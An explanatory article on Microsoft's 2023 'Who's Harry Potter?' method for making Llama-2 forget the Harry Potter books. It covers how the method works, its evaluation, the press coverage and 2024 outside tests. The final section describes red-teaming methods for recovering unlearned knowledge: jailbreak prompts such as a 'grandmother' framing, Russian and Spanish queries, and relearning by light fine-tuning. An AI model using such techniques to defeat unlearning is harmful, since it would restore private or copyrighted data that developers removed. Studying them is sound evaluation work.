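# "Who's Harry Potter?": Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method and how it was received

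## The problem in 2023 and how the method works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen part of its training data. Most early work was on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In October 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) applied the idea to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ronen Eldan worked at Microsoft Research and Mark Russinovich at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. They tried to make Llama-2-7B, which Meta had released that July, forget the Harry Potter books. Later papers use WHP, short for the title, to refer to both the method and the altered model that Microsoft put online.

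A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each prediction is a list of about 32,000 logits. Training runs the model over a great deal of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. What the model learns from one book is spread through those numbers and mixed with what it learns from everything else. In the blog post *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich compared unlearning to taking one ingredient out of a baked cake.

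In 2023, outsiders could not be sure what text Llama-2 had been trained on. Meta's own paper on the model, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), described the training text only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Press and other reports held that it included "books3", which *Cloze Encounters*, an economics paper on the effects of such data, describes as a dataset of full-text pirated books. Eldan and Russinovich's post repeats those reports and adds that books3 contained the Harry Potter series and novels by one of the post's two authors. The reports were right about Llama-2, since the United States District Court, N.D. California, lists Books3 among the sources of the model's training data in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

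That case began in the summer before the WHP paper. Fortune (2023) reported in July that a group of writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Meta over the use of their books. Two years later the judge in *Kadrey* held that Meta's training on the books of the thirteen authors before the court was fair use, but wrote that such training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances and that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. A similar suit against OpenAI and Microsoft is still open, and the parties finished their summary judgment briefs only in November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). So in October 2023 a developer had good reason to wonder what it would do if a court ordered it to remove a book from a trained model.

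The clean solution is to retrain the model without the book, but that is expensive. Touvron and colleagues reported that pretraining Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, took 184,320 GPU hours, or about 21 years on a single chip. In their post, Eldan and Russinovich put the cost of training the largest models of the day at tens of millions of dollars or more. Costs have grown since then. Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training costs of leading models are rising 3.5-fold a year. A developer who gets a steady trickle of removal requests would have to pay for retraining repeatedly.

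### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining without the data to be forgotten, which Eldan and Russinovich call the unlearn target, is still the standard for judging unlearning. Exact unlearning takes a model trained on all the data and returns one that nobody could tell apart from a model trained without the unlearn target. Training involves chance (the order of the data, the random starting values), so the formal definition in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) requires the procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Some schemes achieve this by splitting the training data into parts in advance and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, judges their overhead prohibitive for large language models.

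In its formal version, approximate unlearning requires only that the unlearned model's distribution fall within a chosen tolerance of the retrained model's, under a given measure of distance. Most methods for language models have no proven tolerance. According to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), approximate methods make light updates to the model, offer no formal guarantee, and rely on empirical tests to show that they work.

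The WHP method belongs in this looser group. Its stated objective is to approximate the effect of retraining on X without Y. But Eldan and Russinovich did not have Meta's training data, so they could not build the retrained model to compare their results against. Yoon and colleagues class the WHP method as knowledge editing rather than unlearning, on the ground that it overwrites the model's answers and leaves the influence of the training data in place. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) classes Harry Potter unlearning as approximate unlearning. Both descriptions seem fair, because the method aims at approximate unlearning and works by supplying replacement answers.

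### Why reversing the loss fails

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The obvious first approach to unlearning, called gradient ascent, does the reverse on the unlearn target, penalizing the model for each correct prediction. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that gradient ascent had worked in certain privacy-related settings but found it unpromising for the books, and they gave two examples to explain why.

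In the first example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word in the book is "Harry". A model that knew nothing about Hogwarts could predict this word, because the speaker's name appears earlier in the sentence. Penalizing the prediction therefore does little to the model's knowledge of the novels and instead erodes its grasp of what "my name is" means. The model predicts most tokens in a novel from its general command of English, so penalizing all of them damages its English along with its knowledge of the plot.

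The second example is the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Here the next token depends on the books, and Llama-2 gives almost all of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Reversing the loss still works poorly. With the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the true token), the push on that token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability. If "Ron" has a probability of 99 percent, the push is a hundredth of its maximum size, so the logits of the most probable tokens change most slowly. Most of the probability that "Ron" does lose goes to the runner-up, so after many steps the model's most likely answer is "Hermione", which also comes from the books.

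These examples do not rule the approach out in general. *SoK* (2026), a later survey, still describes gradient ascent as widely used, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a successor, negative preference optimization, as more stable. But the examples do show that a penalty only specifies what the model should avoid. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give it something to write instead, so for every token in the books they sought the prediction of a model that had not been trained on them. They called this the generic prediction. No such model existed, so they estimated the prediction using two methods, which they then combined.

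### The reinforced model

Untraining a model on a text is hard, but training it further on the same text is easy, so the first estimate starts with further training. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned their baseline model, Llama-2-7B-chat, on the unlearn target. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. The resulting reinforced model brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't mention him. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.

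Comparing the two models shows which tokens have to do with the books. Where the extra training raised a token's logit, the token probably owes something to Harry Potter, and the method pushes it down:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is the full list of logits for one position in the text. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so tokens whose logits fell during the extra training keep their baseline score. Eldan and Russinovich first wrote the formula without ReLU and reported that the version with it seemed to work better. Their intuition was that only the increases carry information about the books. The coefficient α multiplies those increases before they are subtracted. They used 5, so a token that gains one point in the reinforced model loses five points from its baseline score. The token with the highest resulting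 score is the generic prediction for that position.

The following example shows the arithmetic, using invented logits and a sentence from the paper. In the sentence, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office, eager to tell his friends about a discovery, and sets off "to find" somebody. Suppose there are only three candidates for the next token.

| Next token (invented logits) | Baseline | Reinforced, case 1 | Generic, case 1 | Reinforced, case 2 | Generic, case 2 |
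|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Hermione | 9 | 10.2 | 3 | 11 | −1 |
| his | 6 | 5.8 | 6 | 5.8 | 6 |

In case 1, the extra training raised the scores of both names. The method subtracts five times each gain, so "Ron", which gained 1.5 points, loses 7.5 and ends at 2.5, while "Hermione", which gained 1.2, loses 6 and ends at 3. The score for "his" fell slightly, but the ReLU turns decreases into zero, so "his" stays at 6 and now has the highest score of the three. Someone who didn't know the books might write "On his way to find his friends".

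Case 2 was the one that worried Eldan and Russinovich. The reinforced model has learned the books better than the baseline has, and it may have learned that Harry is looking for Hermione at this point in the story. If so, its score for "Ron" drops slightly while its score for "Hermione" jumps. The formula then sharply lowers the score for "Hermione" but leaves "Ron" at 10, well ahead of "his". Among these three tokens, the probability of "Ron" rises from about 72 to about 98 percent, so the method uses a name taken straight from the books as the training label.

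A second weakness appears when a passage already mentions one of the main characters. The baseline model often gives the book's own continuation a very high probability, and reinforcement barely changes it, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. This is a problem because passages full of the characters' names are where the forgetting has to happen.

### Anchor terms

The second estimate changes the text without changing the model. Llama-2 completes "Harry Potter studies" with words like "magic" and "wizardry". If a generic name replaces Harry's, the same model will instead predict something that any schoolboy might study. That prediction can then serve as the generic prediction for the original sentence.

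Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages from the Harry Potter books to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to list names and expressions specific to the text, called anchor terms, with a generic substitute for each that would fit the sentence. "Harry" became "Jon", "Ron" became "Tom", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", and "Slytherin" became "Serpent House". The lists also included some whole phrases. Combined, they made a dictionary of about 1,500 anchor terms.

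The replacements stayed fairly close to the originals. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "house-elves" became "magic servants", so the altered text was still recognizably about a school of magic. GPT-4 also already knew the books, which must have helped it identify terms peculiar to them. Eldan and Russinovich raised this point and reported preliminary experiments in which the extraction still worked without such knowledge. They suggested that counting unusual word sequences might be enough for an unfamiliar text, but left the question for later work.

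Eldan and Russinovich did not just swap the names inside the model, by giving the token "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon". They argued that this would hide the knowledge but leave it intact, since anybody could make the same switch in a prompt and translate the output back. They wanted the model to lose the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts", so the training had to pair the real name with an ordinary continuation. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a causal account of why this succeeds and describe the method in terms of a teacher and a student. The teacher is the original model reading the altered text, and the student is a copy that learns to make the same predictions on the unaltered text.

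Substitution creates a new problem in sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'". In the altered version both names are "Jon", so the model predicts "Jon" at the end. When that prediction is used as the training target for the original text, the model learns that a person named Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did produce such inconsistencies, and they made two changes. They left each anchor term out of the loss from its second appearance in a block of text onward, so the model is not trained on its prediction for the final "Harry" in the example. They also lowered the scores of substitutes whose anchor terms had already appeared in the block, because the model is otherwise likely to predict "Jon" again in places where the book has a different word.

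### Combining the two

Algorithm 1 in the paper puts the pieces together, one block of text at a time. The program first copies the block, replacing each anchor term with its substitute. A substitute can have more or fewer tokens than the original, so the program keeps a map of which position in the copy corresponds to which position in the original. Tokenization adds some fiddly work here, as Llama-2 has two different tokens for "Harry" depending on whether a space comes before it. The baseline model then processes the altered copy, and the reinforced model processes the original. Finally the program applies the earlier formula with one change:

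v_generic = v_substituted − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_substituted)

Here v_substituted, the baseline's logits on the altered text, replaces v_baseline. This change fixes case 2, but it is easy to miss because the paper's prose summary refers back to the first formula. Suppose that once "Jon" has replaced "Harry" and Dumbledore has some neutral name, the baseline gives "Ron" 3, "Hermione" 2.5 and "his" 6.2 (again invented numbers). The reinforced model, given the original text, still produces 9.8, 11 and 5.8. "Ron" now shows an increase of 6.8 points and falls to −31, "Hermione" falls to −40, and "his" stays at 6.2, far above both. It no longer matters which friend the reinforced model scores higher, because both names had low scores on the altered text. In the paper's own trials, the two halves of the method worked better together than either did alone.

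The last step is to fine-tune the baseline model on the original text of the books, with the names unchanged. The label at each position is the top-scoring token from the formula. The paper includes a sample passage with its labels. Where Hermione is clutching at Ron, the label for "Ron" is "her", and where the characters direct their wands into every corner, the label for "wands" is "gaze". The first piece of "Ravenclaw" is labelled "the". The label for "Harry" is "Jack", although the published extract of the dictionary replaces "Harry" with "Jon". The two can differ because the dictionary only alters the context, and the label is the token the model then predicts as most likely.

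The model therefore learns to write "Jack" even when "Hermione" and "Ron" appear earlier in the passage, a context that used to make it recite the books. At ordinary positions, the label is usually close to what the baseline would have predicted anyway, so the model needs to change little there, which is presumably how the method avoids the "my name is" problem.

### Data and settings

The unlearn target contained about 3.1 million tokens. The books made up 2.1 million, and the other million was synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the method might unintentionally make a model forget things like the Wikipedia article on the series, and they assumed that a little retraining on such material would restore it. Some forgetting of this kind was to be expected, because a third of the training text imitated such material.

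Eldan and Russinovich split all the text into blocks of 512 tokens. They trained the reinforced model for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, then did the final fine-tuning in two passes at 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and both values are small. Both runs used batches of 8 and added up the results of 16 batches before each adjustment.

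The number of adjustments, or steps, is less clear. According to the paper's text, roughly 150 steps suffice, but the published results stop at 120. On the usual reading of the batch settings, each step covers about 65,000 tokens, so two passes over 3.1 million tokens would take only about 95 steps. The computing time is also unclear. The abstract gives about one GPU hour, while the introduction gives half an hour on four GPUs, or two GPU hours. Neither figure appears to include training the reinforced model or the calls to GPT-4. These details would matter to someone trying to reproduce the work exactly, but they hardly matter when comparing the method with the 184,320 GPU hours of pretraining.

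## What the authors claimed and how the public received it, 2023 to early 2024

Without a retrained model to compare against, Eldan and Russinovich had to judge the forgetting by prompting the model and reading its responses. They used seven standard benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), to check that the model had kept its other abilities. No standard test existed for knowledge of Harry Potter, so they built two of their own.

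### The Familiarity score

Eldan and Russinovich's main test, Familiarity, uses 300 prompts. For each one, they drew a 300-word chunk of the books at random and had GPT-4 write a prompt that someone who knew the series could continue correctly. They asked GPT-4 for a range of difficulty, from hints that only a devoted fan would catch to sentences that name the main characters. In one example from the paper, a wizard stranded in London raises his wand to summon a special transport. The original Llama-2 gives its correct name, the "Knight Bus", while the altered model writes "Magic Express".

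GPT-4 then graded each completion from 0 to 3, counting only references that the prompt had not given away. A 3 meant the completion contained names or details unique to the books. A 2 meant it contained typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt had not suggested. A 1 meant the match could have been a lucky guess, and a 0 meant there was no sign of familiarity. To compute the score, Eldan and Russinovich ignored the 1s and 0s and gave each 3 five times the weight of a 2.

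Eldan and Russinovich did not state what they divided the total by, so the scores are hard to interpret. The original model scored 0.290. If that is an average per prompt, it comes to 87 points over 300 prompts, so at most 17 completions can have contained details unique to the books. If it is a share of the highest possible score, at most 87 could have. Either way, the model produced such details on less than a third of the prompts even before unlearning, so a low score afterward is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears.

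GPT-4 also graded completions poorly. Eldan and Russinovich relied on it while searching for good settings, but they inspected the final model's completions by hand because of GPT-4's "apparent inaccuracy." They gave no error rate, and it is unclear whether the published scores are GPT-4's or their own.

The second test uses next-token probabilities instead of a grader. From the 300 prompts, Eldan and Russinovich picked 30 that they could adapt so that the next token alone would show whether the model knew the books. They sorted the likely next tokens by hand into idiosyncratic and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the idiosyncratic tokens, averaged over the prompts. It can detect knowledge that the model has but that doesn't happen to appear in the text it generates.

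### Results over 120 steps

The table gives part of the published results. The third row is the probability of "magic" as the next token after "Harry Potter studies".

| Training steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Probability score | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| "magic" | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
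| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

Familiarity fell by 86 percent in the first 20 steps, but completions changed at very different speeds from prompt to prompt. In those 20 steps, the probability of the first token of "Gringotts", the goblins' bank, dropped from 0.76 to 0.01, while the probability of "magic" hardly changed. Among the published examples, a prompt about the scar on Harry's forehead took the longest to change. The probability of the first token of "forehead" started at 1.00 and was still 0.19 after 120 steps, by which time "hand" had become the most likely completion.

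The probabilities reported as zero in these results were probably just very small, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Eldan and Russinovich seem to have cut off the unlikely tokens and rescaled the rest, since in one of the paper's examples the original model's two listed candidates add up to exactly 1. Their examples are also hard to reconcile with the overall score. At step 60, the probabilities of "forehead" for the scar prompt and "magic" for the "Harry Potter studies" prompt add up to about 0.60. Those two prompts alone would bring the average over 30 prompts to 0.020, but the reported score is 0.012. Perhaps they counted "forehead" as generic.

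After 120 steps, all seven benchmark scores were 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower. These losses are small, and the claim that general performance was "almost unaffected" seems fair. The comparison at the front of the paper makes the losses look slightly smaller because it uses figures from step 80, when WinoGrande was marginally above its starting value. Microsoft's model card, the description published with the model, repeats the step-80 figures but lists 120 training steps. It also lists half an hour on four A100 chips, which matches the longer of the paper's two computing times.

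Eldan and Russinovich also tested the method on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text. They first mixed the unlearn target into its training data, then reported that the results were qualitatively very similar but published no numbers. Numbers would have been useful because the ordinary Phi-1.5, trained without the books, could have stood in for the retrained model, allowing something close to the comparison that was impossible with Llama-2.

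### Removing each ingredient

Eldan and Russinovich tested the reinforced model and the anchor terms separately to find out whether the method needs both. With the reinforced model alone, no combination of settings lowered Familiarity "by more than a factor of 0.3". That could mean a drop of 30 percent or to 30 percent, but either would leave Familiarity far above 0.007. This version did not work at all on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

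Anchor terms alone did much better. By searching over settings, the authors found a version that matched the full method's Familiarity score but lost more general ability. It scored 0.61 on WinoGrande, against 0.657 for the full method after 120 steps, and 0.70 on ARC-easy, against 0.724. Scores on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, were about the same. So the anchor terms appear to cause most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model mainly limits the damage to everything else. This rests on one parameter search on one model, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

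### Strong claims and stated limits

Eldan and Russinovich made their boldest claims in the abstract. They wrote that they "effectively erase" the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content and that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first effective unlearning technique for generative language models. The second claim depends on what counts as effective, since they also cited earlier work that had reduced privacy risks in language models. In the introduction, they singled out copyright infringement as a problem the technique could address immediately, and they hoped it would lead to more "legally compliant" models. A publisher would presumably ask first whether the model could still reproduce passages word for word, but none of their tests measured this.

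Eldan and Russinovich were much more cautious in the body of the paper, where they reported a few leaks. Asked for famous fictional schools, the altered model still listed Hogwarts first, though it placed the school in a made-up "Harry Hex" series. Asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it answered "Mudblood", exactly as the original model did. Eldan and Russinovich argued that these were Wikipedia-level facts that people could know without reading the books. They guessed that such remnants survived because the unlearn target left out material beyond the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. That could explain why Hogwarts appeared in the list, but it is less convincing for "Mudblood", since the books use the word and the model was therefore trained to avoid it.

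Eldan and Russinovich also conceded that tests based on prompts and completions "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", and they mentioned that token probabilities might reveal hidden familiarity with the books. They thought the books' many invented names had probably helped. They were unsure how well the technique would work on non-fiction, which has fewer such terms to replace, and on textbooks, where much of the content is ideas. The method also benefited from GPT-4's prior knowledge of the series, an advantage it would lack with a lesser-known text.

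The altered model makes up details about Harry Potter instead of responding that the name is unfamiliar. In the paper's example he is a British actor, writer and director, and his two best friends are a talking cat and a dragon. In the example on Microsoft's model card he is a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes. Eldan and Russinovich, who discussed this mainly in their blog post, attributed it to Llama-2's tendency to make something up when asked about an unfamiliar name, and said it was not a byproduct of unlearning. They are probably right about the cause. But the WHP method relies on that tendency, because the training labels are plausible continuations of a story and none of them teach the model to respond that it doesn't know. Such inventions are harmless when the subject is a fictional wizard, but they could be a serious problem if the unlearning target were a real person's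 private data.

### The release and the press

Eldan and Russinovich thought that checking whether a model has forgotten something is like jailbreaking, or looking for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, in that outsiders trying hard will find things the developers miss. So they published the model along with the paper. Eldan uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter*, under a research license. In a blog post on October 4, 2023, the day after the paper was published, he and Russinovich asked readers to try to recover the erased knowledge and share what they found.

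The model card describes the model as essentially equivalent to the original, except that "(almost) all knowledge" of the series is gone, including what the original had learned from sources such as Wikipedia. It also warns users to expect "a few minor leaks". In the paper, however, the loss of Wikipedia-type knowledge was an unwanted side effect, and the leaks consisted of exactly that kind of knowledge.

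Journalists mostly repeated the paper's more confident claims. The technology site VentureBeat reported that the researchers had erased "all knowledge of the existence" of the books from the model, a stronger claim than any in the abstract. But it added that the paper had not been peer reviewed, that the evaluation had limits, and that the method might work better for fiction than for non-fiction.

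AI Business, in *AI Models Can Now Selectively 'Forget' Data After Training*, included more of the caveats but got some of them wrong. It quoted the sentence about adversarial extraction and explained that the model now invents its answers. It also usefully extended the cake comparison from Eldan and Russinovich's post, explaining that the technique doesn't directly remove information but replaces it with something different. But it reported that textbooks "also possess a density of unique terms", when Eldan and Russinovich had written that they lack one, and it confused the reinforced model with reinforcement learning, a different kind of training that uses rewards. The article also suggested that unlearning might spare Microsoft some legal trouble, as the company had promised a month earlier to support customers who faced lawsuits over its Copilot products.

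The work drew attention again in late December 2023, when Bloomberg ran a story, also carried by The Japan Times, about researchers who use Harry Potter to study AI. Russinovich told Bloomberg that he and Eldan had picked the books because everybody knows them, so other researchers could confirm the unlearning for themselves. "Almost anyone can come up with prompts for the model," he said, in a passage that the technology forum Slashdot reprinted under the title *Researchers Have a Magic Tool To Understand AI*. A familiar subject does make it easier for outsiders to notice leaks, but casual prompts are also the kind the model was best prepared for.

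In a commentary of December 28, *How Harry Potter At Hogwarts Helped Microsoft AI Researchers Prove A Point*, MediaPost presented the work as a triumph. According to MediaPost, researchers had long thought it nearly impossible to make a model forget, and Eldan and Russinovich had done it in 30 minutes. MediaPost mentioned none of the paper's limitations but quoted Eldan's message on X, "We'd love it if you tried to break it". The commentary ended with the news that The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which may explain why MediaPost covered an October paper in late December.

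| Limit stated by Eldan and Russinovich | VentureBeat | AI Business | MediaPost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known leaks such as "Hogwarts" and "Mudblood" | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tests may miss adversarial extraction | Kept in general terms | Kept | Dropped |
| Doubt about non-fiction | Kept | Kept, with the reason reversed | Dropped |
| Model invents answers | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Reliance on GPT-4's knowledge of the books | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
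| GPT-4's inaccurate grading | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

None of the three outlets mentioned the leaks the authors had found, which were the paper's only direct evidence that some of the knowledge had survived. Their readers could have learned only that the tests might have missed something.

### Forums and early academic comment

Some of the sharper criticism came from people who had not tried the model. On LessWrong, a forum that regularly discusses AI safety, the post *Who is Harry Potter?* predicted how the method would fail. Its author deliberately made these predictions before looking at any evidence. The first was that the model might still reveal knowledge of the books in contexts unlike them, such as a foreign language or computer code, because the training text was the novels and prose about them. The author suggested a snippet from an imaginary Harry Potter video game that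 breaks off after "Hermione", and expected the model to fill in "Granger".

The second prediction concerned the anchor terms. If Hogwarts becomes "Pigspots" and its four houses become Lion, Eagle, Badger and Snake, any model trained on enough text can recognize a Harry Potter knock-off and will continue it as one. Its predictions then carry over the plot and style of the original, and these become the labels for the unlearned model. To check this, the critic proposed giving the model the opening of such a knock-off and seeing whether it wrote about four houses more often than three or five, as the objection predicts. Nobody in the thread reported running either test. The objection is still a good one, because the substitutes actually used were just as close to the originals.

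In the replies, one commenter thought the aim was to avoid copyright lawsuits, in which case a knock-off just different enough to be safe would do. The post's author answered that Eldan and Russinovich had a stricter goal, a model as close as possible to one never trained on the books. Another commenter found it discouraging that GPT-4 had both written the prompts and graded the answers.

On Slashdot, most of the discussion was about Rowling's prose and whether AI deserves the name. One reader, who couldn't get past Bloomberg's paywall, argued that copyright holders would want a company to undo whatever the model learned from their work. This technique seemed to keep the learning and remove only "the concept of the work", much as somebody who forgets a novel's title and characters keeps what it taught them about storytelling. The argument fits the WHP method, because its labels come from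 a model trained on the books, and the authors wanted to preserve that model's general skill. Another reader, who had skimmed the paper, called it at best a sketch of an idea that might or might not work. Microsoft's publication record for Eldan and Russinovich lists the preprint server arXiv and no journal or conference.

Academics began commenting within weeks. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2023, reported that the model had lost its "memory" of Harry Potter after fine-tuning, but also that Shi and colleagues had soon claimed to break the technique. They had used membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The survey suggested that resistance to a motivated attacker was perhaps too much to expect when the target is a large body of text, and that performance on average prompts might be a better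 measure. That standard may be reasonable for a company worried about what ordinary users will see, but it is less demanding than the one Eldan and Russinovich had chosen. They had written that adversarial probing was the best way to assess unlearning and had released the model for that purpose.

Other researchers soon tested the claims. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which appeared in February, thanks Eldan for correspondence and evaluation prompts. In *The Boy Who Survived*, published in March, Shostack (2024) ran fewer than a dozen trials and called the claim of effective erasure overbroad.

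## Outside tests of the released model in 2024

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) ran the first outside test within weeks of the model's release. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, they looked for passages on which the unlearning had failed. They cut the first four Harry Potter books into about 1,000 chunks of 512 words and scored each chunk by the probability of its least likely tokens under both the WHP model and Llama-2. The two scores were within about 15 percent of each other for 188 chunks. They gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each of these, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 compare them with the real text. GPT-4 rated the similarity at 4 or more out of 5 for 10 of the 188 chunks.

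Shi and colleagues also asked trivia questions. The WHP model correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. It also correctly answered that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but placed the spell in a series called "Magic for Good". Answers like this suggest that the training had weakened the link between the facts and the name Harry Potter without removing the facts. But Shi and colleagues did not compare the model with one that had not been trained on the books, so it is hard to tell how many of the correct answers were guesses. One of them, that a dragon guards treasure, requires no knowledge of Harry Potter.

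The most thorough examination was *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, in which Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo and three colleagues ran eight tests on the released model. The model stayed below Llama-2 on Familiarity throughout, but it did about as well on trivia.

### The starting score

Before trying to extract anything, Lynch and colleagues measured Familiarity, the GPT-4-graded score for Harry Potter content in a model's completions. The WHP model scored 0.09, 77 percent lower than Llama-2's score, which implies that Llama-2 scored about 0.39.

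Lynch and colleagues' score of 0.09 is about thirteen times the 0.007 that Eldan and Russinovich reported, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. Lynch and colleagues gave each completion 1 point if it had details unique to the books and 0.2 if it had typical themes, then divided the total by the number of completions. It is not known what Eldan and Russinovich divided by. Lynch and colleagues also used only a later version of GPT-4 for grading, cut each completion off at 20 tokens and always took the most probable token.

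The percentage drops are easier to compare, because the divisor cancels out and both groups used the same relative weights. Eldan and Russinovich's scores fell by 98 percent, compared with 77 percent in this test. The remaining difference presumably comes from the grading and the completion settings. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) also suspected the grader in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, citing Guo.

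### Asking in other ways

Lynch and colleagues tried two jailbreak prompts. One told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter, and the other asked for help remembering books that the user's grandmother used to read aloud. These prompts raised the WHP model's Familiarity modestly and narrowed the gap with Llama-2.

Lynch and colleagues next put either the first few lines of the first book or a summary of the series before each test prompt. Familiarity rose again, but this is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it appears. They tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries, but even the one-paragraph summary names Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Hogwarts and Voldemort, and a model with no memory of the books could copy those names into a completion. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore references that appeared in the prompt, but it is unclear whether this covered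 the summary.

Adam Shostack, a security specialist, used much simpler methods. In March 2024 he reported ten queries he had run on a home computer after converting the model to another file format. Two of the responses mentioned Harry Potter explicitly. One defined "muggle" correctly but credited the books to Terry Pratchett, and the other named "Michael Scott" as the author. Two more used similar names, with a "Harry Harris" series and a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". Shostack later asked why a British man named Harry Potter might find his name a nuisance, and the model explained that the man shared it with the hero of J.K. Rowling's series. This was the model's clearest answer, but Shostack left it out of the count.

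Shostack's ten queries show that the model could still produce Harry Potter content, but not how often. Several were repeats or near-repeats, and he ran no control on the original Llama-2. He also reported the misses, writing in *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* on the Shostack + Friends Blog that the model "did pretty well" on his first attempts. When he asked what "mudblood" meant, the model described a creature with both light and dark magic, even though it had produced the word when Eldan and Russinovich asked for the wizarding insult.

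### Russian and Spanish

The unlearning used English text. To test whether the model had also forgotten the books in other languages, Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian. The WHP model and Llama-2 both scored much lower than in English, and the WHP model still scored below Llama-2. They took this as a sign of "meaningful cross-lingual generalization", but cautioned that Llama-2's poor performance in these languages limited what the test could show.

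Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked the WHP model in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Severus Snape were. It correctly identified all three as characters in Rowling's series and added that Snape teaches at a school of magic. In English, it had described Harry Potter as a British actor. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that Lynch and colleagues had made the same observation, but that is not what Lynch and colleagues reported.

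The two results are compatible, though, because an average over many translated prompts can fall while some direct questions still get correct answers. Two of the three Russian questions also mentioned the Harry Potter books, and all three asked for the kind of general knowledge found in an encyclopedia. Forgetting probably carried over to Russian in part, so the LessWrong critic who had predicted leaks in foreign languages was partly right.

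### Relearning by light fine-tuning

If unlearning has only suppressed knowledge rather than removed it, a little fine-tuning on related text may bring back much more than that text contains. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books, using 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in another, or about 1 and 10 percent of the whole series. They trained only a small set of added parameters, on a single graphics card, to imitate an attacker with few resources.

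After training on 8,000 sentences, the WHP model came close to Llama-2's score before any extra training, but it scored lower than a version of Llama-2 trained on the same sentences. This is a substantial recovery, but some of it may be ordinary learning. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, pointed out that the excerpts directly answer some of the test prompts, such as the one about Harry's friends.

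Hu and colleagues' own experiment avoids this problem, although it does not test the model that Microsoft released. They first trained Llama-2-7B further on the novels, question-and-answer pairs and fan discussions, then applied the WHP method to it. Next, they fine-tuned the unlearned model only on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. Such relearning recovered the name in more than 70 percent of cases when the unlearning had been light, but more unlearning made recovery harder.

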